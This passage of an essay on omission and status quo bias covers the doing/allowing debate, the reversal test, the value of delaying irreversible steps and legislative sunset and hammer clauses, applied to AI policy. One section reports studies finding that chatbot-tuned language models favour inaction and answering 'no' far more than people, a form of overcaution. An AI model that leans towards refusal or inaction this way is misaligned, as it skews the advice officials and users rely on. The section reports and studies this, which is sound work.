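Baron and Ritov call the reluctance a bias because it prevents people from achieving their own goals about outcomes. They do not claim that people break rules they accept, and they note that the tendency persists in people who are aware of it. Their argument therefore depends on the assumption that outcomes are what people care about, or should.

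That assumption is reasonable for the vaccine. The parent is choosing for one child and doesn't know whether that child would die from the vaccine, the flu or neither. Refusing a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 raises the child's chance of dying. A parent who refuses because "I would rather not be the one who did it" is considering their own feelings more than the child's interests.

In the tennis story, by contrast, the outcomes are identical, so a subject who thinks it worse to recommend the dressing than to say nothing is not accepting a worse outcome. To show that this subject is mistaken, one would have to show that the difference between doing harm and allowing it has no moral importance, which is a philosophical question.

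Philippa Foot defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm with two cases in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people from drowning pass another person who also needs help, and that person dies. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people think the rescuers may drive past the first person but may not drive over the second. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference. Foot argues that people's right against interference is stronger than their right to assistance.

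Another argument for distinguishing between killing and failing to prevent a death is practical. A person can meet a duty not to kill by doing nothing, but a duty to prevent every preventable death would take up their whole life.

James Rachels had argued the other side in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and inferred that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight of its own. This inference goes too far, because a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and still matter in others. Jones's motive is also so bad that it may obscure the effect of other factors.

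Handfield and colleagues suggest a more practical reason for treating harmful acts more strictly than omissions. If one person drops litter on a beach and perhaps fifty walk past it, punishing the one is easier than punishing the fifty. They tested this idea with a five-player game for real money. One player could gain 40 units by pressing a red button that cost a victim 120, and two others could undo the harm for 40 units between them. In a second version, the harm required two people to act and only one to stand by, so punishing the bystander became the cheaper way to protect the group.

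In both versions, players still gave heavier punishments to those who acted than to those who failed to act, though they shifted slightly towards whoever was cheaper to punish. Many punished both, especially players who considered that equally fair. Saving effort therefore explains at most a small part of the pattern. The same reasoning also gives no grounds for excusing a legislature that fails to pass a national AI law. Thousands of potential beneficiaries could lobby for the law, but only one legislature can pass it, so excusing the legislature for harm it could have prevented saves no effort.

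### Can governments use the distinction?

The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that the distinction between acts and omissions does not apply to governments. Some economists had estimated that each execution prevented as many as 18 murders. If that were true, Sunstein and Vermeule argued, a state that refused to execute murderers would be choosing a policy under which more innocent people died, and it could not defend itself by saying that private criminals did the killing.

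Their reasoning has three main steps:

1. A government always has some policy on what private people may do. It forbids an activity, permits it, or forbids it and then enforces the ban to a certain degree.
2. Permitting an activity, or enforcing a ban weakly, is therefore one of the policies it could choose. It is not an absence of policy.
3. So a government should compare the results of its possible policies and cannot discount the harms it permits merely because it permitted them.

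A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that studies of the kind that produced these estimates could not show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on murder rates. The moral argument does not depend on the estimates, however, and would apply to any activity that a government could restrict.

Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005). She accepted that governments have special duties to protect people, but denied that failing to deter a murder is equivalent to carrying out an execution. Officials kill someone on purpose in an execution, but not when a murder occurs that a harsher policy would have prevented. Steiker also argued that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify other brutal or disproportionate punishments if they deterred enough crime. Most people would reject such punishments while agreeing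 that the state must protect its citizens.

Steiker's reply works well for executions, but it is a much weaker defense of inaction in technology policy. A regulator who lets a company release an AI model does not intend for a criminal to misuse it, just as one who blocks the release does not intend for a patient to miss out on a treatment the model would have helped to find. Because neither choice involves purposeful killing, her main objection doesn't apply, and the first two steps of Sunstein and Vermeule's argument look sound.

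A defender of the distinction could still appeal to Foot. Stopping a rescuer from reaching a drowning person seems closer to doing harm than failing to swim out oneself. A government that bans a useful product in a way stops a rescuer, while one that permits a dangerous product fails to prevent harm. On this view, the harms of a ban should count for more than equal harms of permission, so the law should permit by default.

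Sunstein and Vermeule could answer that the government is already involved when it permits something. Courts enforce an AI company's contracts, and police would remove protesters who blocked the entrance to its data centre. That seems right, and it means a legislature cannot ignore foreseeable harms just because private companies cause them. But a legislature may still hesitate because a ban uses force against people who may have done nothing wrong. It can give equal weight to deaths caused by a ban and deaths caused by permitting the technology, and still want a justification for coercing people. The real disagreement between the two camps is about how strong that justification should be, and it concerns the value of liberty more than the difference between acts and omissions.

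None of this excuses the developer, since training a model is an act whatever the government does.

### Omission bias in language models

Officials who use AI models for advice may introduce another source of omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set a moral rule against a greater benefit, such as whether to legalise medically assisted suicide. Others set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

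The language models tested recommended inaction more often than people did, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

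The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of the question. Human answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average when the question changed from whether it was wrong to do something to whether it was wrong not to do it. The models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that, in the final experiment, researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version that Meta had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that tuning did not, and neither did one tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that, at least for Llama, the biases came from training the model to behave in ways that people rate as good.

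*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying injured in the road. The first question is whether to have a friend put it down. The second is whether to stop the friend, who is about to do so. A model that answers "no" to both recommends doing nothing both times, although the deer suffers in the first case and dies quickly in the second.

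Models recommended inaction twice in 6% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17.9% and Grok 4.3 in 11.9%. In each of three model families, the larger model did so less often than the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. Some models leaned toward action instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended action twice in 23% of cases and inaction twice in only 6%.

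These percentages depend partly on the study's design. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which different moral theories disagreed, and the rates were much lower on the scenarios they left out. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so a model that said "no" to everything would have scored 100%. Cheung and colleagues had found that models tend to answer "no", which may account for part of the measured omission bias. Question format can also have a large effect. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements. GPT-4o was among the models with amplified bias in the 2025 study but had the lowest rate in the 2026 one.

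Lee and colleagues also tried four ways to reduce the bias in eight of the models. The table gives the average percentages.

| Instruction to the model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step first | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
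| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Reasoning before answering helped, although about half of the fall in repeated inaction became repeated action instead. The two instructions that began with a quick answer made the results worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models then rationalised their first answer. The most capable models of late 2026, many of which reason at length before answering, may well do better, but the study did not test them.

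People seem willing to take moral advice from AI. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) reports that MBA students and ethics experts rated AI advice as highly as a human expert's. It is less clear whether biased advice changes people's decisions, since Cheung and colleagues studied only the advice.

When an official consults a model with omission bias, the wording of the question could determine the answer. Suppose an agency must decide whether an AI product goes on sale next week. If the sale will go ahead unless the agency objects, the model may advise against objecting. If the sale needs the agency's approval, the model may advise against approving, on the same evidence. Its advice would then reinforce whichever default the law had set.

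An official could check for this by putting both versions to the model in separate conversations and seeing whether it recommends the same outcome. The check matters more when many officials use the same model, because their copies would tend to lean the same way, whereas human advisers would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

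## When keeping the status quo is reasonable

Reversing a question can expose bias in people as well as in language models. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Bostrom and Ord imagined a safe and affordable treatment that would raise human intelligence. Critics of such treatments had warned that smarter people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suggested asking these critics whether it would be good to safely lower intelligence. Most would presumably say no. They would then have to think that people already have about the right amount of intelligence, which would be a surprising coincidence.

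The argument has five steps:

1. A quantity such as average intelligence could have a wide range of values.
2. Very few of these values are local optima, meaning values at which a small change in either direction makes things worse.
3. Without some special reason, then, the present value is unlikely to be a local optimum.
4. Anyone who thinks that an increase and a decrease would both be bad is claiming that it is one.
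5. That person therefore owes a reason. If they cannot give one, others may suspect status quo bias.

This burden applies in argument and is separate from the legal question of who must prove a product safe. The conclusion is also only a suspicion, which a good reason can remove. For example, if an office thermostat is set to 20°C, someone who opposes both 19°C and 21°C can explain that the staff tried several temperatures and liked 20°C best. The third step fails here because people chose the value for its effects. That step is much more convincing when nobody chose the value.

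Some opponents of change pass the reversal test without arguing that the present level is best. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposed genetic enhancement partly because it would give parents more control over what their children are like. Bostrom and Ord note that Sandel seems to want parents to have less control than they have now, so he doesn't need to explain why the present level would happen to be the best one. They are more critical of the US President's Council on Bioethics. In its report, the council worried about much longer lives and said that it would not favour shorter ones either, but it dropped the subject after adding that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal.

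### The double reversal test

A critic could admit that the current value is not the best and still think that the burdens of changing it would outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test partly to address this reply.

In their example, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have developed a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage, and people take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Should they put fresh poison in the water to keep their intelligence the same?

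Almost everyone would refuse to add new poison to the water after the poisoning ends. But leaving the water alone has the same result as taking the therapy without any poisoning. So someone who approves of the therapy during the poisoning, and would not add poison afterwards, has a strong reason to approve of the therapy even if there had been no poisoning. Schools would have to adjust to cleverer children in either case, so people's refusal to add poison already reflects the transition costs.

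In this example, "status quo" can mean either the present state of the world or the default. Taking the therapy keeps people's intelligence as it is, while leaving the water alone keeps the default but lets their intelligence change.

But omission bias may distort the answer. People would have to act to keep their present intelligence, and in Ritov and Baron's 1992 experiments, reluctance to act was stronger than attachment to the existing state. People may also refuse to add the poison because they think it wrong to poison anyone, whatever the effect on average intelligence. Bostrom and Ord set such moral rules aside and consider only consequences, but people answering the question may be unable to.

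### Costs, risks and adaptation

Transition costs are probably the most common good reason for leaving things alone. Bostrom and Ord accept that the metric system is better than American units but that the United States might still be right not to switch. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, vehicles and buildings would no longer fit. But these costs arise only once, while the benefits of a change may last for generations. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, adds that the effort of deciding can also be a good reason. A cyclist may sensibly take the same route every day rather than work out the best one each time.

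The risk of a change is a good reason to keep the status quo if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, with both weighted by probability. Uncertainty alone is not a good reason, because a change can also turn out better than expected. Keeping the status quo also has risks. For instance, forgoing technology that makes people more intelligent might leave them less able to stop pandemics.

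Adaptation can explain why the current value of a trait is a good one. The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably close to ideal, since natural selection would have worked against worse ratios. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this reasoning works for intelligence. Food is now plentiful enough to support a brain that uses more energy, and abstract thought is more useful in modern life than it was on the savanna. Some useful combinations of genes may never have evolved. Natural selection also favours people who leave more descendants, whether or not their lives are better.

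People also adapt to their circumstances within their own lifetimes. Bostrom and Ord cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred their current service, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group received. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% preferred the reliable one. Some households with frequent power cuts may have bought generators, so they would gain less from a better supply. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the study is still fairly good evidence of bias.

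Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* suggests that status quo bias may have some lasting adaptive value. A habit of leaving working arrangements alone probably protects people from many bad ideas. But an instinct that helped people in slowly changing surroundings may be a poor guide when surroundings change every few months.

### The value of what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. People can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, as well as for the amount of value it contains.

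Nebel illustrates this with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. However good the new children are, they do not make up for the loss of the first ones. Nebel argues that if Cohen's principle is right, preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. For example, a critic of intelligence enhancement could say that raising or lowering intelligence would damage existing ways of life. This is the kind of reason the reversal test requires. Nebel calls it only a partial rescue, because the benefits of higher intelligence might still outweigh the damage.

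Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, expresses the principle as a condition for replacing one thing with another:

y − x > Δ(x)

Here x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that the existing thing gets.

Suppose a town's old library is worth 10, and any existing library gets an extra weight of 5. A new library worth 16 would justify demolition, because the gain of 6 exceeds 5, but one worth 13 would not. If the town builds the one worth 13 anyway, that library now gets the extra weight. Replacing it with the one worth 16 would gain only 3, so the town should keep it. The principle then protects a building that the town should never have built, which Bader considers a serious problem.

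The same would happen with technologies. If a school system has a reason to keep its human tutors because they are an established part of school life, it may have a similar reason to keep tutoring software some years after switching to it. The principle is therefore most useful before a technology is widely adopted.

Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who care only about consequences can explain many of these cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. On that view, the old library was worth more than 10 all along. The two accounts will often lead to the same policy advice, which is to find out what people value in an existing arrangement before replacing it.

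Cohen's principle protects particular things, such as a language, a craft or an institution. Nobody cherishes a speed of technological change in this way, but rapid change threatens many existing things at once, so the principle will tend to favour a slower pace. However, the people alive today are also existing things of value, and faster progress in AI would help to preserve them if it led to earlier cures.

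### How widely the test applies

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test's burden of proof can be met in a way that its inventors, Bostrom and Ord, missed, and that the test is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than they recognised. Bostrom and Ord had said that the test applies in principle to any continuous quantity, though they admitted that its usefulness varies and that it may change fewer minds about economic policy.

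Clarke is right that the reversal test has a limited range, at least in technology policy. Some choices have no opposite, such as whether to approve an AI model, where a regulator has no option beyond refusal to compare with approval. The test also covers only judgements about overall consequences, and an opponent may object instead to the means of a change, such as coercion.

The size of the change matters too. Someone who opposes setting the thermostat to either 5°C or 35°C is not showing bias, because the best temperature could be anywhere in between. Bostrom and Ord accept this in a footnote. Many AI proposals are equally drastic. A person can oppose both a total ban on training AI models and unlimited public subsidies for it without thinking that present policy is exactly right.

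The test is still useful when a quantity comes in degrees, the proposed change is modest, and the objection is about results. Disputes about the pace of AI development often meet these conditions.

### Keeping the pace of AI development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September.

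Suppose a legislator says that AI should go neither slower nor faster than it does now. Nobody can test this view until the legislator explains which status quo they mean. Imagine an index of AI capability that stands at 100. It rose 20 points in the past year, and the yearly gain is growing by 10 points a year.

| What stays as it is now | Gains in the next three years | Index after three years |
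|---|---|---|
| The level of capability | 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| The speed | 20, 20, 20 | 160 |
| The acceleration | 30, 40, 50 | 220 |

If the legislator wants to preserve the present speed of AI development, the view is hard to defend. That speed results from investment, chip supply and competition between companies, not from a judgment that society adapts best at 20 points a year. The expense of enforcing a limit would be a fair reason not to slow development down, but the speed is rising, so holding it at 20 would require a limit too.

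A legislator who wants to leave the acceleration alone can use the argument about enforcement, because that requires no new limit. But AI would then be gaining 50 points a year in the third year, two and a half times as many as now. If the legislator's evidence is that society is coping with the present speed, we can infer little from it about whether society could cope with the faster one. Automated AI research might also raise the acceleration, and then the estimate of 220 would be too low.

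To preserve the current level of capability, the legislator would have to support a halt. The reverse question is whether it would be good to withdraw the past year's improvements. Many people who favour a halt would probably say no, so they need a reason for stopping at today's level. A fairly good one is that people have some experience with today's models and none with much stronger ones, and a stronger model may be impossible to take back once it has spread. Supporters of a halt can give this reason without claiming that today's level is best, as long as they think it is dangerous to go further before knowing more.

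A version of the double reversal test can clarify what the legislator objects to. Suppose a worldwide chip shortage was about to slow AI development. If the legislator would not pay to restore the earlier speed, a slower pace can't seem so bad in itself, and the legislator needs another reason to oppose slowing down on purpose. One reason could be that a shortage affects every developer, while a national law would restrain only some of them. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this problem as intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The objection is then about rivals, and an international agreement might address it.

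### Waiting before an irreversible step

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain results with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision quasi-option value.

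Suppose that a company could build a powerful AI system and that nobody could reverse this step. There is an 80% chance that the system would be beneficial, with a value of +100, and a 20% chance that it would be harmful, with a value of −300. The expected value of building it now is:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = +20

This is better than never building it, so a planner who compared only these two options would build. Now suppose that waiting a year would cost 10 and reveal which case holds. The company would build the system if it was going to be beneficial and otherwise abandon it, for a value of 0. The expected value of waiting is then:

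0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = +70

If the company learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble a year later and has lost 10, so the expected value is only +10. The case for delay therefore depends on what people learn during it.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if they might learn nothing. If q is the probability that the year reveals the answer, waiting is worth 80q + 20(1 − q) − 10, or 10 + 60q, which exceeds 20 whenever q is greater than one in six.

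Waiting can also be reasonable if it gives researchers time to learn how to make the system safer. If after a year they still could not tell whether it would cause harm, but had cut the chance of harm from 20% to 10%, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 50.

The result depends just as much on the harm being irreversible. If the company could notice the harm early and shut the system down, losing 30 instead of 300, building now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30, or +74. That is slightly better than waiting, even if waiting is certain to reveal whether the system is harmful.

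The value of waiting to learn is harder to calculate in real cases. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year's chance to learn was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvements. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

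It also matters whether people can learn without taking the step. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) contrast an oil company, which may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast, with biologists, who can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone developing the land. If only development provides the information, the case for some development is stronger, and the important question is how much is needed.

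Delaying the training of larger AI models gives researchers time to use existing ones to improve methods of monitoring and control. But some facts about how a larger model behaves may remain unknown until somebody trains it. Developers could look for these by training one and testing it under tight security, without releasing it. This works only if the training and testing are themselves reasonably safe.

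Waiting can do far more harm than it does in the example. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day. In the paper's simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%.

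That figure depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33% (1 − 40/60). The model also includes only the interests of existing people, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom declined to argue that this is the correct moral stance.

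Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. Delays should be longest when research makes fairly slow but worthwhile progress. If research makes the technology safer very quickly, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting mostly just leads to more deaths. But if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

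Anthropic has postponed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027 to address safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the company learns or fixes in the meantime and how much it loses to rivals.

The OECD notes that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, because governments cannot recover money spent on preventing warming and may be unable to reverse warming they failed to prevent. Delaying AI could also do irreversible harm, since a patient may die before a cure arrives. A halt meant to last a year could go on much longer if someone has to act to end it and nobody does. Whoever orders a halt should therefore state at the outset what they hope to learn and when they will decide whether to continue.

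## Sunset clauses, deadlines and what the law does when nobody acts

An ordinary law, like a halt that lasts until someone ends it, can remain in force much longer than intended. Legislators' status quo bias may explain some of this. But a law can outlast its support even if no legislator is biased, because changing it requires several people who want different things to agree.

### Why laws persist when nobody is biased

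In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled an official who makes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject, as when a school board proposes a budget. If voters reject the budget, spending goes to an amount already set in law. This amount is the reversion point, the policy that applies if decision-makers fail to agree on a new one.

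Suppose the deciding voter prefers a budget of $5 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion point is $3 million, this voter will accept anything up to $7 million, because $7 million is as far from $5 million as $3 million is. If the reversion point is $1 million, the voter will accept up to $9 million. A board that wants to spend a lot therefore does best when the voter's alternative to its proposal is very bad. Romer and Rosenthal's later work on Oregon, where the reversion amount was sometimes too low to keep a district's schools open, supported this prediction.

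In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to the US Congress, where a bill often needs more than a simple majority. Ending a Senate debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house. Krehbiel called the members whose votes complete these larger majorities pivotal.

Suppose AI policies lie on a line from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a ban). A bill needs the consent of two pivotal voters, one at 3 and one at 7, and each prefers policies closer to their own position. If the law is now at 5, the voter at 3 blocks tightening it to 6, and the voter at 7 blocks loosening it to 4. One of them would likewise block any change to a law anywhere between 3 and 7. The law would stay at 5 even if a majority of members preferred 6.

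A law at 1 can change, because both pivotal voters want something stricter. The voter at 3 will accept anything between 1 and 5, since those two points are equally far from 3. Whether the new law ends up at 2 or just under 5 depends on who writes the proposal.

Federal law on AI training is close to 0 on the scale, so if the pivotal voters were at 3 and 7, we would expect Congress to have changed it by now. One explanation is that a pivotal voter is much nearer to 0. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (June 2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. A president who holds that view can veto changes and keep the law near 0 with the support of just over a third of either house. Another explanation is that real bills do several things at once. A member who wants federal safety rules may still vote against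 a bill that also cancels state rules.

### Policy drift

A law's effects can change even if nobody amends it. Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called this policy drift. For example, Congress set the US federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from July 2009, and by 2025 inflation had cut its purchasing power by about a third. Hacker pointed out that drift can be deliberate. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a programme can still weaken it by blocking updates.

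A law can drift a long way before a legislature corrects it. If it starts at 7 on the line and changing circumstances gradually weaken it, one of the two pivotal voters will resist any repair until it falls below 3.

In AI, drift could come from changes in how developers build models. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would place duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed for a given capability each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without falling under the law, even though its text had not changed.

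Drift could also make the law cover too much, since companies tend to use more computing power over time and harmless models might cross the threshold. The bill lets a Commerce Department official correct that by raising the threshold. The official could not lower it, so only Congress could restore coverage of models that have fallen below it.

### Three ways to move the reversion point

Legislators can decide in advance what will happen if their successors do nothing. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A delayed start date brings a duty into force later without another vote. A hammer clause puts a strict rule into effect if an agency misses its deadline for writing a more considered one.

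| Provision | What happens if nobody acts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | The law stays | Anyone who wants to change it |
| Sunset clause | The law ends | Supporters of the law |
| Delayed start date | The duty begins | Opponents of the duty |
| Hammer clause | The strict rule applies | The agency, under pressure from firms that fear the strict rule |

Suppose the pivotal voters are again at 3 and 7, and Congress passes a rule at 6 after a disaster. Without a sunset clause, the rule survives once the alarm fades, because the voter at 7 will block any attempt to weaken it. If a sunset clause returns the law to 1 after five years, a simple renewal fails, because the voter at 3 prefers 1 to 6. Supporters then have to offer something at 5 or below, so the clause has shifted bargaining power to the voter who wanted the weaker rule.

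A delayed start date has the opposite effect. Suppose Congress passes the rule at 6, to start in two years, and the law stays at 1 until then. Opponents propose keeping the law at 1. Anyone above 3.5, the midpoint between 1 and 6, prefers to let the rule start, so the voter at 7 blocks the proposal and the rule takes effect. If later elections put both pivotal voters below 3.5, they will cancel the rule.

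A legislature can also order a review by a certain date. This doesn't move the reversion point, because the law continues whether or not anyone reads the review.

### Whether legislatures review temporary laws or just renew them

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued that legislatures should often prefer temporary laws when responding to newly recognised risks. They know little when they first act, and an expiry date makes them decide again once they know more. It also gives a later legislature a share of the power that the first one would otherwise keep. Like delaying an irreversible step, setting an expiry date helps only if someone learns more about the risk in the meantime.

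Legislatures often renew laws that were set to expire. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act dates from 1974, and Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. Congress set an end date for 16 surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

American states tried sunset reviews on a larger scale. Colorado began in 1976 by giving certain agencies an end date, and about 35 other states soon passed similar laws. By 1990 about a third of these states had repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, in which a permanent commission with its own staff studies each agency before its end date. The state has abolished or merged dozens of agencies since the 1970s.

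*Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (Sofia Ranchordás, 2014) compares temporary laws in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. Legislatures often add sunset clauses to win over opponents rather than to learn from the results, and Ranchordás argues that such clauses must come with a proper evaluation. The experience of Texas fits this argument. But most of the evidence comes from well-known examples, which cannot show what share of temporary laws get a serious review.

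Sometimes a law expires even though most legislators would keep it. In March 2004, the US Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons to a bill. It then rejected the bill, and the ban expired that September. An expiry date can also give leverage to people with unrelated complaints. A 2015 law lets American companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long renewal. Congress has kept the law in force with short extensions, though it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025.

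### Hazardous waste

By 1984, many members of Congress had lost confidence in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its head had resigned the year before in a scandal over the clean-up of toxic waste sites. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set.

The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 included hammer clauses, which take effect if an agency misses a deadline. Companies were putting untreated hazardous waste into landfills, lagoons and wells. Congress scheduled a ban on this for each group of wastes, to start on a set date unless the EPA had first set treatment standards or found the ban unnecessary to protect health and the environment. The ban on solvents and dioxins was to start in November 1986, and the ban on the last group on 8 May 1990.

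For some wastes in the middle of the schedule, Congress chose a softer penalty. If the EPA missed its deadline, companies could still use a landfill, provided it met certain technical requirements and they certified that no practical treatment was available. This rule ended in May 1990, when the full ban was due to apply to any waste the agency had not dealt with.

The EPA issued its rule on solvents and dioxins the day before its deadline, and the rule for the last group on the day of its deadline. It did not set standards in time for some wastes in between, and the softer penalty applied to them. This record is much better than 14%.

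The likely reason is that the hammer changed what industry wanted. A company that dislikes regulation normally gains when an agency is slow, and can slow it further by demanding more studies or going to court. Under the 1984 law, delay would have left chemical companies with waste they could not legally bury. Even a fairly strict treatment standard was better for them than a ban, so they had a reason to help the agency finish.

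The EPA's speed led to errors, and in 1992 a federal appeals court sent back parts of the last rule because they did not meet the law's requirements. The agency could also delay a ban by up to two years where the country lacked enough capacity to treat a waste. It used this power, probably wisely, because a hammer clause that stops hospitals and factories from disposing of waste at all would soon create a majority for repealing it.

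### Passenger safety in commercial spaceflight

In December 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the design or operation of commercial spacecraft for the safety of the people on board. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, and it could restrict a feature that had caused a serious injury or a dangerous failure. Passengers would fly at their own risk after the company told them about the dangers. The moratorium was meant to last eight years while the industry gained experience.

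In 2012, Congress extended the eight-year pause in regulation to October 2015, and in 2015 it extended the pause again to October 2023. In 2024, after several short extensions, it moved the end date to 1 January 2028. If that date holds, the pause will have lasted 23 years.

The industry developed much more slowly than Congress had expected. Blue Origin carried its first paying passenger in July 2021, so for most of the period there were no passenger flights to learn from. That made the early extensions reasonable, but the latest one, in 2024, is harder to defend because the research organisation RAND had concluded in a 2023 study for the FAA that Congress should let the bar expire. Ending the period after a certain number of flights, rather than on a date, would have matched its purpose better.

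Extending the bar was easy. Its supporters put the 2012 and 2024 extensions into large aviation bills that Congress wanted to pass for other reasons. Few people outside the industry paid attention, since the passengers were few and mostly wealthy. Members who favoured regulation also had little to gain from fighting over the date, because expiry would only have let the FAA start writing a safety rule, which could take years.

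### Deep-sea mining

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, companies need approval from the International Seabed Authority to mine the seabed beyond national waters. In 2021 the Authority had rules for exploration but none for commercial mining. A 1994 agreement on carrying out the convention lets a member state demand that the Authority's Council finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and someone has applied to mine, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application anyway.

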